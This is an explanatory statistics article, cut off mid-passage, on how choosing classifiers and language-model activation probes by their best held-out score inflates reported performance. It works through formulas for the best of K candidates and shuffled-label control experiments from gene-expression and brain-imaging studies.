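# Selection inflation: how choosing classifiers and probes by held-out score overstates performance, and what random-label controls reveal

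## What is a held-out score, and which choices are made with it?

Selection inflation is an upward error in a classifier's reported performance. It arises when researchers try many versions of a classifier, keep the one that scores best on examples set aside for checking, and publish that score. Suppose a laboratory has 100 blood samples, some from patients with a disease and some from healthy people, and its chemists want a program that tells the two groups apart from chemical measurements. They try 50 methods of cleaning up the measurements and check each one on samples the program did not learn from. The best method gets 78 of the 100 samples right, so they publish an accuracy of 78%. The chemists have not cheated or miscalculated, but some of the 50 methods happened to suit these particular samples, and picking the top score favours those methods. On the next batch from the same clinic,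 the chosen method will, on average, score below 78%.

The same thing can happen wherever people search for a good classifier, including in studies of gene activity, chemometrics (the statistical analysis of chemical measurements), machine learning generally, and recent research on how language models work internally.

### Fitting and scoring

A classifier is a rule that assigns an example to a class. An example's label is its correct class, here "patient" or "healthy". Fitting a classifier means adjusting the numbers inside the rule so that its answers match the labels of a set of examples as closely as possible. A fitted classifier usually does better on those examples than on others, because fitting adapts it to their chance features as well as to any real pattern. Researchers therefore leave some examples out of fitting, and the classifier's performance on these is its held-out score.

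Holding back 30 samples out of 100 leaves only 70 to learn from and a score that rests on only 30. Cross-validation uses every sample for both fitting and scoring. The chemists divide the samples into, say, ten folds of ten, fit the classifier on nine folds, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been used for scoring once. The average over the folds is the held-out score. Records from the same person belong in the same fold, or the classifier may score well by recognising people. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 subjects, where the sample size for a claim about new people is 30.

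Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score. Most classifiers give each example a number, which a decision threshold turns into a yes or a no. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well these numbers rank the examples, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example (a patient, say) gets a higher number than a random negative one. Chance performance scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

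Classifiers can also use measurements taken inside a language model. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on these activations, for instance to tell true statements from false ones. A monitor is a classifier meant to flag unwanted behaviour of an AI system in use, including its misuse, and a probe can serve as one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the language model has already computed the activations, running the probe adds very little cost, whereas running a second language model on every request could double the bill.

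### Development data and an untouched test set

Development data are the data researchers use to fit candidates and choose among them. An untouched test set is data they use for neither and score only once, at the end. The laboratory's 100 samples are all development data, because it used the scores on them to choose the recipe. The 78% is a held-out score, since no sample helped fit the classifier tested on it, but it is not a score on an untouched test set.

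A data set's name doesn't reliably show whether it was used to make choices. "Validation set" usually means held-out data for making choices, but *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) treats "validation set" and "test set" as synonyms for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because most papers both developed and tested their models on its validation set. Baygin and colleagues propose reserving "test" for data with no role in development. Under their usage, any subset used to decide when training stops or which settings to use remains development data. If the chemists score two recipes on a test set and keep the better one, that set becomes development data too.

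Small studies can rarely spare samples for a test set, so they usually use nested cross-validation instead, which repeats the whole selection inside each outer training set.

### What researchers choose by held-out score

A candidate is one complete option in a search. The laboratory's 50 candidates were all preprocessing recipes, meaning ways of filling in missing values, removing a drifting baseline or putting measurements on a common scale. Researchers also use held-out scores to choose features, the measurements that the classifier may use. Lai, Reinders and colleagues (2006), in *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, describe a common routine for choosing genes. Researchers rank the genes by how well each separates the classes, score a classifier that uses the top gene, then the top two and so on, and keep the set with the best score. They also choose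 the classifier family, such as logistic regression, random forests or support vector machines, and the settings within it, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* experiments with ten classification methods and treats the choice of method and the choice of settings as separate sources of bias.

The random seed and the stopping point are also choices, though they hardly look like it. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In a neural network, it fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, which *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found contribute about equally to the variation between otherwise identical runs. Anyone who trains the same network from ten seeds and reports the best run has searched over ten candidates. Networks also learn in many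 passes over the data, and researchers often stop training where the held-out score peaks, so each check of that score adds a candidate.

With probes, the held-out score is also used to choose the network layer, the rule for token pooling and, if the probe has to raise an alarm, the decision threshold. The language model Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and a probe can be fitted at any of them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe at every layer for each of six training datasets, 480 in all, and kept the one with the highest AUROC for each dataset. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chose layer 31 of the same model after one round of cross-validation, but a later round ranked layer 30 first. When neighbouring layers score so similarly, chance can easily decide which one is chosen.

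Pooling is necessary because a text has many tokens but the monitor must give one verdict. The researcher can average over the tokens, take the highest-scoring token, take the highest average in a sliding window, or train the probe to weight the tokens. The researcher then chooses a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set it on validation data by minimising a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Tuning the threshold can make accuracy or an error rate like this one look better than it should, but it does not change AUROC.

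These choices multiply, so five preprocessing recipes, four classifier families and ten settings for each make 200 candidates. Researchers often search in stages to keep the number down. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first fixed the probe type and the pooling rule, picked the five best layers by average AUROC, and then compared combinations of three probe types and three ways of using the tokens across those layers. A staged search fits fewer candidates than the full grid, but it still selects the best performer at every stage. Some studies avoid this kind of selection. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states that, for one of its benchmarks, it did not use calibration or test performance to choose any layer, pooling rule, template, feature, solver or threshold.

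Choosing by held-out score is fine, and a researcher with 80 layers has to pick one somehow. It becomes a problem when the researcher also reports the score used to make the choice as the result. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of language models, selects a layer for each model by validation performance and cautions that this performance does not independently confirm the choice of layer.

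### What selection inflation is

Selection inflation is the selected candidate's expected reported score minus its expected score on fresh data of the same kind, collected in the same way. "Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole study, each with a new sample of the same size, the same candidates and the same rule for picking the winner. In any single repetition, the winner may score higher on fresh data than its reported score. Inflation is therefore a property of the procedure, and one disappointing replication does not measure it.

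Selection is essential to the definition. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on when to accept an update to a model, the validation score of a single model fixed in advance is unbiased, meaning right on average, but the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average.

Suppose the laboratory's winning recipe, with its reported score of 78%, gets 70% right on a very large number of fresh samples. The reported score was then eight points too high in this study, and selection inflation is the average of such gaps over repetitions of the study. Now suppose that another recipe, which the chemists passed over, would have got 72% right. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measure the winner's optimism from the true value of the best candidate, which gives six points here. They count the other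 two points, lost by picking the wrong recipe, as regret. Averaged over repetitions, optimism and regret add up to selection inflation. Figures for selection inflation and for optimism in this sense are therefore not directly comparable.

Cross-validation also tends to understate performance slightly, because each classifier it scores is trained on only part of the data, while the final classifier is trained on all of it and is usually a little better. This error is smaller than the inflation, but it can hide some of it when a cross-validated score is compared with the final classifier's results on fresh data.

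### Label leakage, real improvement and a changed source

The terminology is confusing. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) uses "winner's curse" for the tendency of a winning score to overstate performance. Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EasyClassifier*, call it "selection bias", which was already the name of a different error in gene expression research.

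Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined reports that a handful of genes could identify tumours almost without error. They found that the original researchers had selected the genes using the labels of all the samples, including those later used for testing. They then randomly shuffled the labels of 62 colon samples 20 times, which removed any real relationship between genes and labels. Selecting genes with all the shuffled labels still gave an average error close to zero for a set of 128 genes. Cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in every fold gave an error between 0.40 and 0.45, about what guessing would give.

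That error is label leakage before the split. A single pipeline, run once, can produce it, because the labels of the supposedly held-out samples have already shaped the features. In selection inflation, each candidate's score can be unbiased, and the error enters only when someone picks the highest. Lai and colleagues found both errors in the gene literature and judged leakage the more severe. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) worked with blood samples from 59 people and 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each. Using the labels to pick measurements before splitting the data raised the AUROC for Parkinson's disease from 0.711 to 0.998. Picking them by their variance, which requires no labels, had no such effect. Fixing leakage does not remove selection inflation. When Hassanat and Altarawneh moved all preprocessing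 inside the training folds, most of the optimism in their comparisons of classifiers remained, because they still measured performance by the winner's own score.

Part of a winner's lead over the other candidates is real. If the laboratory's average recipe has a true accuracy of 66%, the published 78% is twelve points higher. Four of those points are a real improvement, since the winner's true accuracy is 70%, and the other eight are inflation. Only data that played no part in the choice can separate the two. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, and then measured its loss on separate test data. The chosen seeds had a lower test loss than the median seed by 0.008 on average (the typical gain was smaller, 0.003), which is a real improvement. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compares the best-scoring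 configuration with a randomly picked one, so the raw figure mixes luck with real differences between candidates. Roth separates them by sample size, because the lucky part shrinks as datasets grow while the real differences remain.

Finally, a classifier can lose accuracy because the data come from a different source, such as another hospital or instrument. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is a change of source. If years of tuning against the old images had caused the drops, later models should have lost the most, because they had more tuning behind them. They lost less than earlier models, and the ranking hardly changed.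 Roth cites the same drops as evidence that reuse of the test set had inflated the scores, but the original analysis does not support that reading.

A change in the source of the data can affect a monitor's performance far more than any lucky choice of monitor. The simplest linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, trained on short prompts, missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in very long ones. Even an untouched test set could not have revealed the failure on long prompts if it contained only short ones.

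## Why does the best of many held-out scores overstate true performance?

Every held-out score equals the candidate's true performance plus an error that depends on which examples are in the sample, and picking the highest score tends to select a candidate with a positive error. Suppose two of the laboratory's recipes both have a true accuracy of 70%, but one scores 73% and the other 68%. The chemists report 73%. On a different set of samples the other recipe might score higher, but the chemists would still report the higher figure.

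Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest score overstates true performance on average, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The truly best candidate's own score is right on average. The highest score is never below that score and is sometimes above it, so on average it exceeds the best candidate's true performance. It exceeds the true performance of the selected candidate, the one with the highest score, by at least as much, because that candidate cannot be truly better than the best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions, where managers who rank options by unbiased estimates should still expect the option they pick to fall short of its estimate.

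### How far a single score strays

The size of the effect depends first on how noisy each score is. Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the true accuracy is p, one answer has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the truth:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

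For a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes, p is 0.5, so 100 examples give a standard error of 0.05, or five percentage points. Halving the standard error takes 400 examples.

With few examples, even a single classifier can seem to work on data that contain no signal. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 data sets of random numbers, divided each at random into two classes, and ran three common types of classifier on them with ten-fold cross-validation. The true accuracy was 50%, but with fewer than 100 examples some measured accuracies reached 70%. Repeating the cross-validation 20 times barely reduced the variation, and leaving out one example at a time increased it. The same thing happened with real brain recordings made before a stimulus appeared, which could not yet contain the information the classifier was meant to detect.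 *Cross-validation failure* (2017) also attributes large error bars in cross-validation to small samples.

Combrisson and Jerbi also calculated how high an accuracy must be before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. A single guessing classifier, tested once, has less than a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 70% on 20 examples, 62.5% on 40, 58% on 100 or 53.6% on 500.

### The best of fifty

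Now suppose there are K candidates, all with true accuracy p, and their errors are independent with the same standard error s. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each score is then p plus s times a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is p plus s times the largest of K such draws. If m_K stands for the average value of that largest draw, then

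expected highest score = p + m_K × s

and the selection inflation is m_K × s. The multiplier comes from an integral:

m_K = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integrand covers the case where one draw lands at x and the other K − 1 fall below it. The factor K is needed because any of the draws could be the largest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) evaluates a closely related integral, the average gap between the largest and smallest of K draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, m_K is half that gap. For 50 draws the gap is 4.498, so m_50 is about 2.25.

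The laboratory had 50 recipes and 100 samples. If half the samples came from patients and the measurements contained no information about the disease, every recipe would have a true accuracy of 50%. With independent errors, the best score would average 50 + 2.25 × 5, or about 61%, which is above Combrisson and Jerbi's 58% threshold for a single classifier. There is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 50 recipes would exceed 58%.

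The best score also varies from study to study. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give formulas for the mean and standard deviation of the largest of K normal draws. For 50 draws, the standard deviation of the largest is about 0.46 times that of a single draw, or 2.3 points in the laboratory's case. A best score of 59% or 64% would not be unusual.

The same calculation accounts for the highest accuracies that Combrisson and Jerbi saw. They looked at 100 random data sets, so these accuracies were effectively the best of 100. With 40 examples in each data set, the formula gives about 70% for the best of 100.

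The table gives the inflation, in percentage points, for independent candidates that all have a true accuracy of 50%.

| Candidates (K) | m_K | 50 examples | 100 examples | 400 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

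Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. With 100 examples, adding a second candidate inflates the best score by 2.8 points, while going from 50 candidates to 100 adds only 1.3 points. Even 10,000 candidates would raise m_K only to about 3.9. Cutting a search from 50 candidates to five roughly halves the inflation, about the same reduction as using four times as many examples.

Textbooks often approximate m_K as √(2 ln K). This formula describes how slowly m_K grows when K is very large, but it is an upper bound, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds it very inaccurate for small K. At K = 50 it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, which would put the laboratory's best score at 64% instead of 61%.

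AUROC needs a different standard error. When a classifier's outputs are unrelated to the classes and no two examples tie, the standard error with a positive examples and b negative ones is

√((a + b + 1)/(12ab))

The standard error of AUROC for a classifier that performs at chance is a standard result for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard error is 0.058, so the best of 50 independent candidates would average an AUROC of 0.63 even though each has a true AUROC of 0.5. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the standard error is 0.097 and the best of 50 averages 0.72. Collecting more negatives hardly helps in that case, because with only 10 positives the standard error stays above 0.091 however many negatives there are.

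### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Independent errors are the worst case in the calculations so far, but they are unusual in practice because researchers normally score all their candidates on the same examples. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, every score rises together, without favoring any one candidate.

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. One can then write each error as a shared part with standard deviation s√r plus a separate part with standard deviation s√(1 − r), a decomposition that *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) also uses. The shared part averages zero and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the separate parts compete, so the inflation becomes

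m_K × s × √(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the laboratory's inflation on uninformative measurements falls from 11.2 points to 3.6. The best of 50 then averages 53.6%, compared with 58% when r = 0.5. Two classifiers guessing between two equally common classes have a correlation of 0.9 if they give the same answer on 95% of the examples. Two versions of one classifier with slightly different penalties on large weights can easily agree that often. A decision tree and a linear classifier usually agree less, so searching across ten different methods can inflate the result more than searching over ten neighbouring settings of one method.

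An experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues shows how much shared examples help. They used 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark to choose among eight configurations of one language model, which differed in prompting and in how randomly the model picked its words. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, selection inflation (the sum of their optimism and regret measures) was 3.5 points. When each configuration instead answered a different eight of the 64, inflation was 21.4 points. Part of the increase comes from the smaller question sets, which make each score about 2.8 times as noisy. The rest arises because easy or hard questions no longer raise or lower all the configurations' scores together.

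### When some candidates really are better

Candidates in a real search differ in quality. Let t be the standard deviation of their true accuracies, and let s now be the standard deviation of the noise they do not share. If the true accuracies and this noise are both normally distributed, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the winner's score exceeds the candidates' mean true accuracy by m_K√(s² + t²) on average.

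The lead divides between luck and quality in proportion to their variances. This gives

selection inflation = m_K × s²/√(s² + t²)

real gain = m_K × t²/√(s² + t²)

If s = 0.04, t = 0.03 and K = 50, the winner's score is 11.2 points above the average candidate's true accuracy. Of those points, 7.2 are inflation and 4.0 are real improvement. This noise level is about what 140 examples give at an accuracy of 66%. The search was still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would have gained nothing on average.

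In this example, the truly best of the 50 candidates is 6.7 points better than average, so the search captures 60% of the available gain. With four times as many examples, s falls to 0.02, inflation drops from 7.2 points to 2.5, and the real gain rises from 4.0 to 5.6. Inflation falls by almost two-thirds, whereas it would only halve if the candidates were equally good. Less noise makes each score more accurate and also makes the search more likely to pick a better candidate.

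For a given amount of noise, differences in quality between candidates can only reduce selection inflation. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, and when the candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a similar result for the gap between the winning score and the true performance of the best candidate. It also shows that if equally good candidates are scored on the same data and their errors are normal, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the correlations between the errors.

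Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options to show how the bias shrinks as the differences between their true values grow. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, because an error in the original simulation made the bias seem to shrink too quickly. With equal true values, the winner's estimate was too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, which matches m_3. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the best option won 73% of the time but the bias was still 0.54, so a search can usually choose correctly and still produce a clearly inflated score. At a separation of three standard deviations, the best option won 98% of the time and the bias was 0.07.

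### Where the calculation breaks down

The normal curve fits poorly when classifiers are nearly perfect. A classifier with a true accuracy of 96% can score at most four points above it, but a normal curve allows scores above 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues saw this in three groups of eight classifiers, all with true accuracies above 95%, when they scored each classifier on its own eight examples. The normal curve predicted optimism of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the measured values were 2.1 to 2.4. Across all their experiments, measured optimism was typically 60% of the normal prediction with a total of 16 examples and 96% with 1,024.

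Viakhirev and colleagues prove that for independent errors, whether or not they follow a normal curve, the average of the largest error cannot exceed √((K − 1)/(2K)) times the square root of the candidates' summed variances. For the laboratory's 50 recipes on uninformative measurements, this limit is about 25 points. That is a useful guarantee, but it is too loose to serve as an estimate because it is more than twice the 11.2 points from the normal calculation.

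In cross-validation, the training sets overlap and each example helps to fit the classifiers tested on other examples, so the classifiers' answers are not fully independent and the simple standard error is only approximate. The errors also may not centre on zero. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, report classification rates below chance in small data sets with weak effects, so 50% is not quite the right starting point for the calculation in such data.

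A single correlation r is also a simplification, because real searches contain clusters of similar candidates. Suppose the 50 candidates are five unrelated methods, each tried at ten settings that give almost identical answers. The search is then more like a choice among five candidates than among 50, and on uninformative data with 100 examples the inflation is closer to 5.8 points than to 11.2. Counting the classifiers a researcher fitted can therefore overstate the inflation.

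Counting only the fitted combinations can also understate the inflation, because the derivation assumes a single choice among candidates fixed in advance. In a staged search, each choice depends on earlier scores. A researcher who compares five recipes, then four classifiers, then ten settings might fit only 19 combinations, but any of the 200 in the full grid could have won. The safe value for K is therefore 200, which gives a limit of about 14 points of inflation with 100 examples and no signal.

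Held-out scores overstate performance even more when researchers use earlier scores to build new candidates. Suppose 50 classifiers guess independently at random on 100 held-out examples from two equally common classes. A researcher reverses all the answers of any classifier that got less than half right, then combines all 50 by majority vote. The classifiers now average about 54% on those examples, and the vote gets about 71% right, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Choosing the best of the original 50 would have given a score of only 61%.

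The vote scores well because it combines a little luck from every classifier. The researcher looked at only 51 scores, but chose one of 2^50 possible votes by deciding whether to reverse each of the 50 classifiers. The vote's score was biased even before it was compared with any other, because the researcher built the vote using scores on the same examples. The formula for the best of K does not apply to a candidate built this way. Limiting the bias from repeated use of one test set requires either fresh data or special algorithms.

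## How well can a searched-for classifier appear to do on random labels?

The formulas for the best of K scores depend on how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated, which researchers rarely know for a real search. They can instead shuffle the class labels of their own data and rerun the whole search, in which case the best candidate can beat chance only by luck.

Anne-Laure Boulesteix and Carolin Strobl did this in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), using two public data sets. One gives the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples (40 tumour, 22 normal), and the other gives the activity of 5,908 genes in 102 prostate samples (52 tumour, 50 normal). The results are error rates, so selection inflation makes them too low.

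### 124 classifiers on shuffled labels

Boulesteix and Strobl wanted a search that an ordinary statistician could carry out in limited time with standard software. They took ten well-known classification methods, including random forests, support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours (which assigns a sample the most common class among the k samples most similar to it). For six of the methods, they varied the number of genes, from 10 to 500, and the statistic used to rank the genes. For some, they also varied a setting such as the number of neighbours. This gave 124 candidates, of which 45 were versions of k-nearest neighbours and only one was a support vector machine. They scored each candidate, including its gene selection, by five-fold cross-validation, so the label leakage that Ambroise and McLachlan found does not affect the results.

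With the true labels, error rates ranged from 11% to more than 35% on the colon data and from about 6% to more than 20% on the prostate data. Nearest shrunken centroids, a method that compares each sample with an average profile for each class, had the lowest error on the colon data (11%) but one of the highest on the prostate data (21%). Because a method's ranking can change this much between datasets, a researcher has good reason to try several.

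Boulesteix and Strobl then shuffled the labels 20 times and ran all 124 candidates on each shuffle. They balanced the shuffling so that both real classes received the new labels in the same proportions. In the colon data, about 26 of the 40 real tumours and 14 of the 22 normal samples got the label "tumour" each time. This kept the shuffled labels from resembling the true ones by chance.

Shuffling the labels leaves each sample's gene measurements unchanged, so genes that are correlated in real tissue stay correlated. Artificial data made of independent random numbers would lose these correlations, and the candidates' errors would no longer be correlated in a realistic way.

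The lowest of the 124 error rates had a median of 31% over the 20 shufflings of the colon data, and 41% for the prostate data. A researcher who reported only the best classifier could thus have claimed 69% accuracy on shuffled colon labels.

### What counts as chance

The size of the effect depends on the definition of chance performance, and Boulesteix and Strobl give three. Tossing a coin for each sample gives an error of 50%. Assigning labels at random in their actual proportions gives 46% on the colon data. Calling every sample a tumour gives 35.5%, because only 22 of the 62 samples are normal. On the prostate data, where the classes are almost equal, all three figures are between 49% and 50%.

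Boulesteix and Strobl say the minimum error is much lower than all three baselines. That is fair for the prostate result, which is at least eight percentage points lower. The colon result is 19 points below a coin toss but less than five points below the rule that always predicts "tumour".

On fresh prostate samples with random labels, the selected classifier's error would be about 50% whatever it predicted, so selection inflation is roughly nine points. On the colon data, inflation depends on how often the classifier predicts "tumour". Its true error would be 35.5% if it always did so and 46% if it did so for 65% of samples, so inflation is probably between 4 and 15 points.

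For the prostate data, with 102 samples and a true error of 50%, the standard error is about five points, so the formula for the best of K predicts an inflation of about 13 points for 124 independent candidates. The measured inflation is nine points, which the formula would predict for about 18 independent candidates. The 124 candidates are not independent, because many are close variants of one another and all are tested on the same samples.

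### Tuning one method or choosing among ten

Boulesteix and Strobl also restricted the search in several ways to separate the effects of tuning a method and choosing one. The table gives some of their median error rates on shuffled labels.

| Search | Candidates | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (median of all error rates) | – | 43% | 52% |
| Best random forest | 4 | 40% | 52% |
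| Best across ten methods, with gene selection fixed | 16 | 34% | 46% |
| Best version of k-nearest neighbours | 45 | 33% | 43% |
| Best of all | 124 | 31% | 41% |

On the colon data, the full search lowers the error by 12 percentage points compared with no selection. Comparing 16 candidates from ten methods, with the ranking statistic and number of genes fixed for each, accounts for nine of those points. On the prostate data, it accounts for six of 11. Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that the choice of method is the main source of bias, but extensive tuning of a single method can produce about as much bias as a modest comparison of ten. Searching 45 versions of k-nearest neighbours brought the error within two points of the full search on both data sets.

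For k-nearest neighbours, varying the number of neighbours, the number of genes and the ranking statistic all helped lower the error of the best version. On the prostate data, the best of the 45 versions had a median error of 43%. Fixing either the number of neighbours or the number of genes raised this to 45%, and fixing the ranking statistic raised it to 47%. When only the number of neighbours could vary, the best version had an error of 50%.

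The four random forests differed only in how many genes each tree considered at a split. With random labels, choosing the best of them lowered the error by two points compared with a typical forest, from 42% to 40% on the colon data and from 54% to 52% on the prostate data. With the true labels, all four had the same error to the nearest point. When candidates perform this similarly, choosing the best one can lower the error only slightly by chance.

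### Why the best error did not rise in smaller samples

Boulesteix and Strobl also ran the 124 candidates with the true labels on random subsamples containing 60% to 95% of each data set, using 20 subsamples of each size. The median of the lowest error stayed at about 12% to 13% for the colon data and 5% to 6% for the prostate data at every size, although classifiers normally get worse when they have less data to learn from.

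They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Each classifier got worse with fewer samples, but its estimated error rate also became noisier, so the lowest of the 124 error rates fell further below the typical one. A researcher looking only at the lowest error rate would not see that the smaller sample had made the classifiers worse.

*Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* (Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2016) checked its winners on separate data, which Boulesteix and Strobl did not have. The study compared 264 ways of classifying brain scans for two tasks: telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years. It drew two separate groups of people 2,000 times, each time picking the method with the highest cross-validated accuracy in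 one group and measuring its accuracy again in the other.

When the groups were larger, the winner was more accurate in the second group, but its accuracy in the group used for choosing could fall, because inflation shrank faster than real performance improved. For the prediction task, the highest apparent accuracies all came from small groups. Similarly, in 55 published results for the patient-or-healthy task that Mendelson and colleagues took from a review, smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy.

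### The shuffled-label minimum as a baseline

Boulesteix and Strobl recommend testing the chosen classifier on untouched data when the sample size is about 150 or more. For smaller studies, they propose reporting the lowest error on the true labels beside the median of the lowest errors on shuffled labels. For the colon data, a researcher would report that gene measurements reduced the minimum achievable error from 31% to 11%. Listing every result would confuse readers, and an average would depend on how many good or bad classifiers the researcher included.

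This is much better than reporting 11% alone. The same search produces both numbers, so trying more candidates lowers the baseline error as well. The baseline also accounts for the class proportions and the similarity of the candidates, with no need to estimate a correlation. An error 20 points below what the search typically finds on shuffled labels is good evidence that the genes carry information about the disease. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the minimum error varies between shufflings, which a formal p-value takes into account.

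However, the 11% is still the score by which the classifier was chosen, and the comparison does not correct for that selection. Without any measurements, the best available rule has an error of 35.5%, although readers may take "from 31% to 11%" to mean that doctors without gene measurements would be wrong 31% of the time.

The shuffled-label result does not measure the inflation on the true labels. Obst, Al-Zubaidi and colleagues (2021) come close to treating it as if it did in *Five weeks of intermittent transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation shape neural networks*. They used brain scans to classify 34 overweight men as having received real or sham nerve stimulation, and an algorithm searched for the most informative set of brain regions. One set of four brainstem regions gave an accuracy of 79%. They rightly included the search in their permutation control, but they describe the control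 as allowing an estimate of overfitting.

Inflation on true labels generally differs from inflation on shuffled labels, partly because scores far from 50% are less noisy. With 62 samples, the standard error is 6.3 points at a true error of 50% and 4.5 points at 15%. Real differences in quality between the candidates reduce inflation further. If those differences are as large as the noise the candidates do not share, and the number of candidates and the correlation between their errors stay the same, the earlier formula gives about half the inflation found on shuffled labels. For the colon data, the gap between no selection and the best of all is 12 points. Treating the whole gap as inflation would raise the reported 11% to 23%, and treating half of it as inflation would raise it to 17%.

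Simulations can supply unlimited fresh samples, so cross-validated error can be compared directly with error on new data. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) tuned several classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation on 40 simulated samples with 1,000 measurements each. In one version the labels were unrelated to the measurements, and in the other a tenth of the measurements differed between the classes. The table shows how far the lowest cross-validated error fell below the error on fresh data.

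| Classifier | Gap without signal | Gap with signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest shrunken centroids | 11.6 points | 3.0 points |
| k-nearest neighbours | 7.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Support vector machine | 2.5 points | −0.4 points |

For nearest shrunken centroids, the lowest error was 3 points below the true error with signal (10.6% against 13.6%) and 11.6 points below it without signal (38.4% against 50%), so the gap with signal was about a quarter of the gap without it. For k-nearest neighbours it was almost three quarters, so no single factor would have converted one gap into the other for both classifiers. The negative figure is probably due to cross-validation slightly overestimating error. With 400 samples and 100 measurements, Tibshirani and Tibshirani found gaps of less than three points even without signal.

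The brain-scan results also fit this pattern. At equal sample sizes, Mendelson and colleagues found more inflation in the prediction task, where average accuracies were 60–70%, than in the patient-or-healthy task, where they were 70–90%.

Inflation on the true labels can also exceed the shuffled-label figure. When one class is much larger than the others, classifiers trained on shuffled labels may all predict that class. Their scores would then be nearly identical, so the search would gain almost nothing, although the same candidates might differ on the true labels and produce some inflation.

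The baseline also accounts only for choices that the rerun repeats. Boulesteix and Strobl note that researchers can also try several ways of normalising the measurements or filtering out genes, which their experiment left out. A researcher who adjusted an analysis by hand over several months may be unable to repeat the process on shuffled labels.

### Repeated adjustment despite cross-validation

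Varma and Simon reported in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006) that the lowest of several cross-validated errors is biased, although many researchers think of cross-validation as protection against overfitting. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) calls it "overfitting by observer" when a researcher keeps adjusting a method to improve its cross-validated score.

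Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *I tried a bunch of things*, using EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their 24 volunteers had watched rapid streams of letters containing one or two digits. The classifiers had to tell from the recordings whether a volunteer had seen one digit or two, but the researchers shuffled the labels so that the correct AUROC was 0.5.

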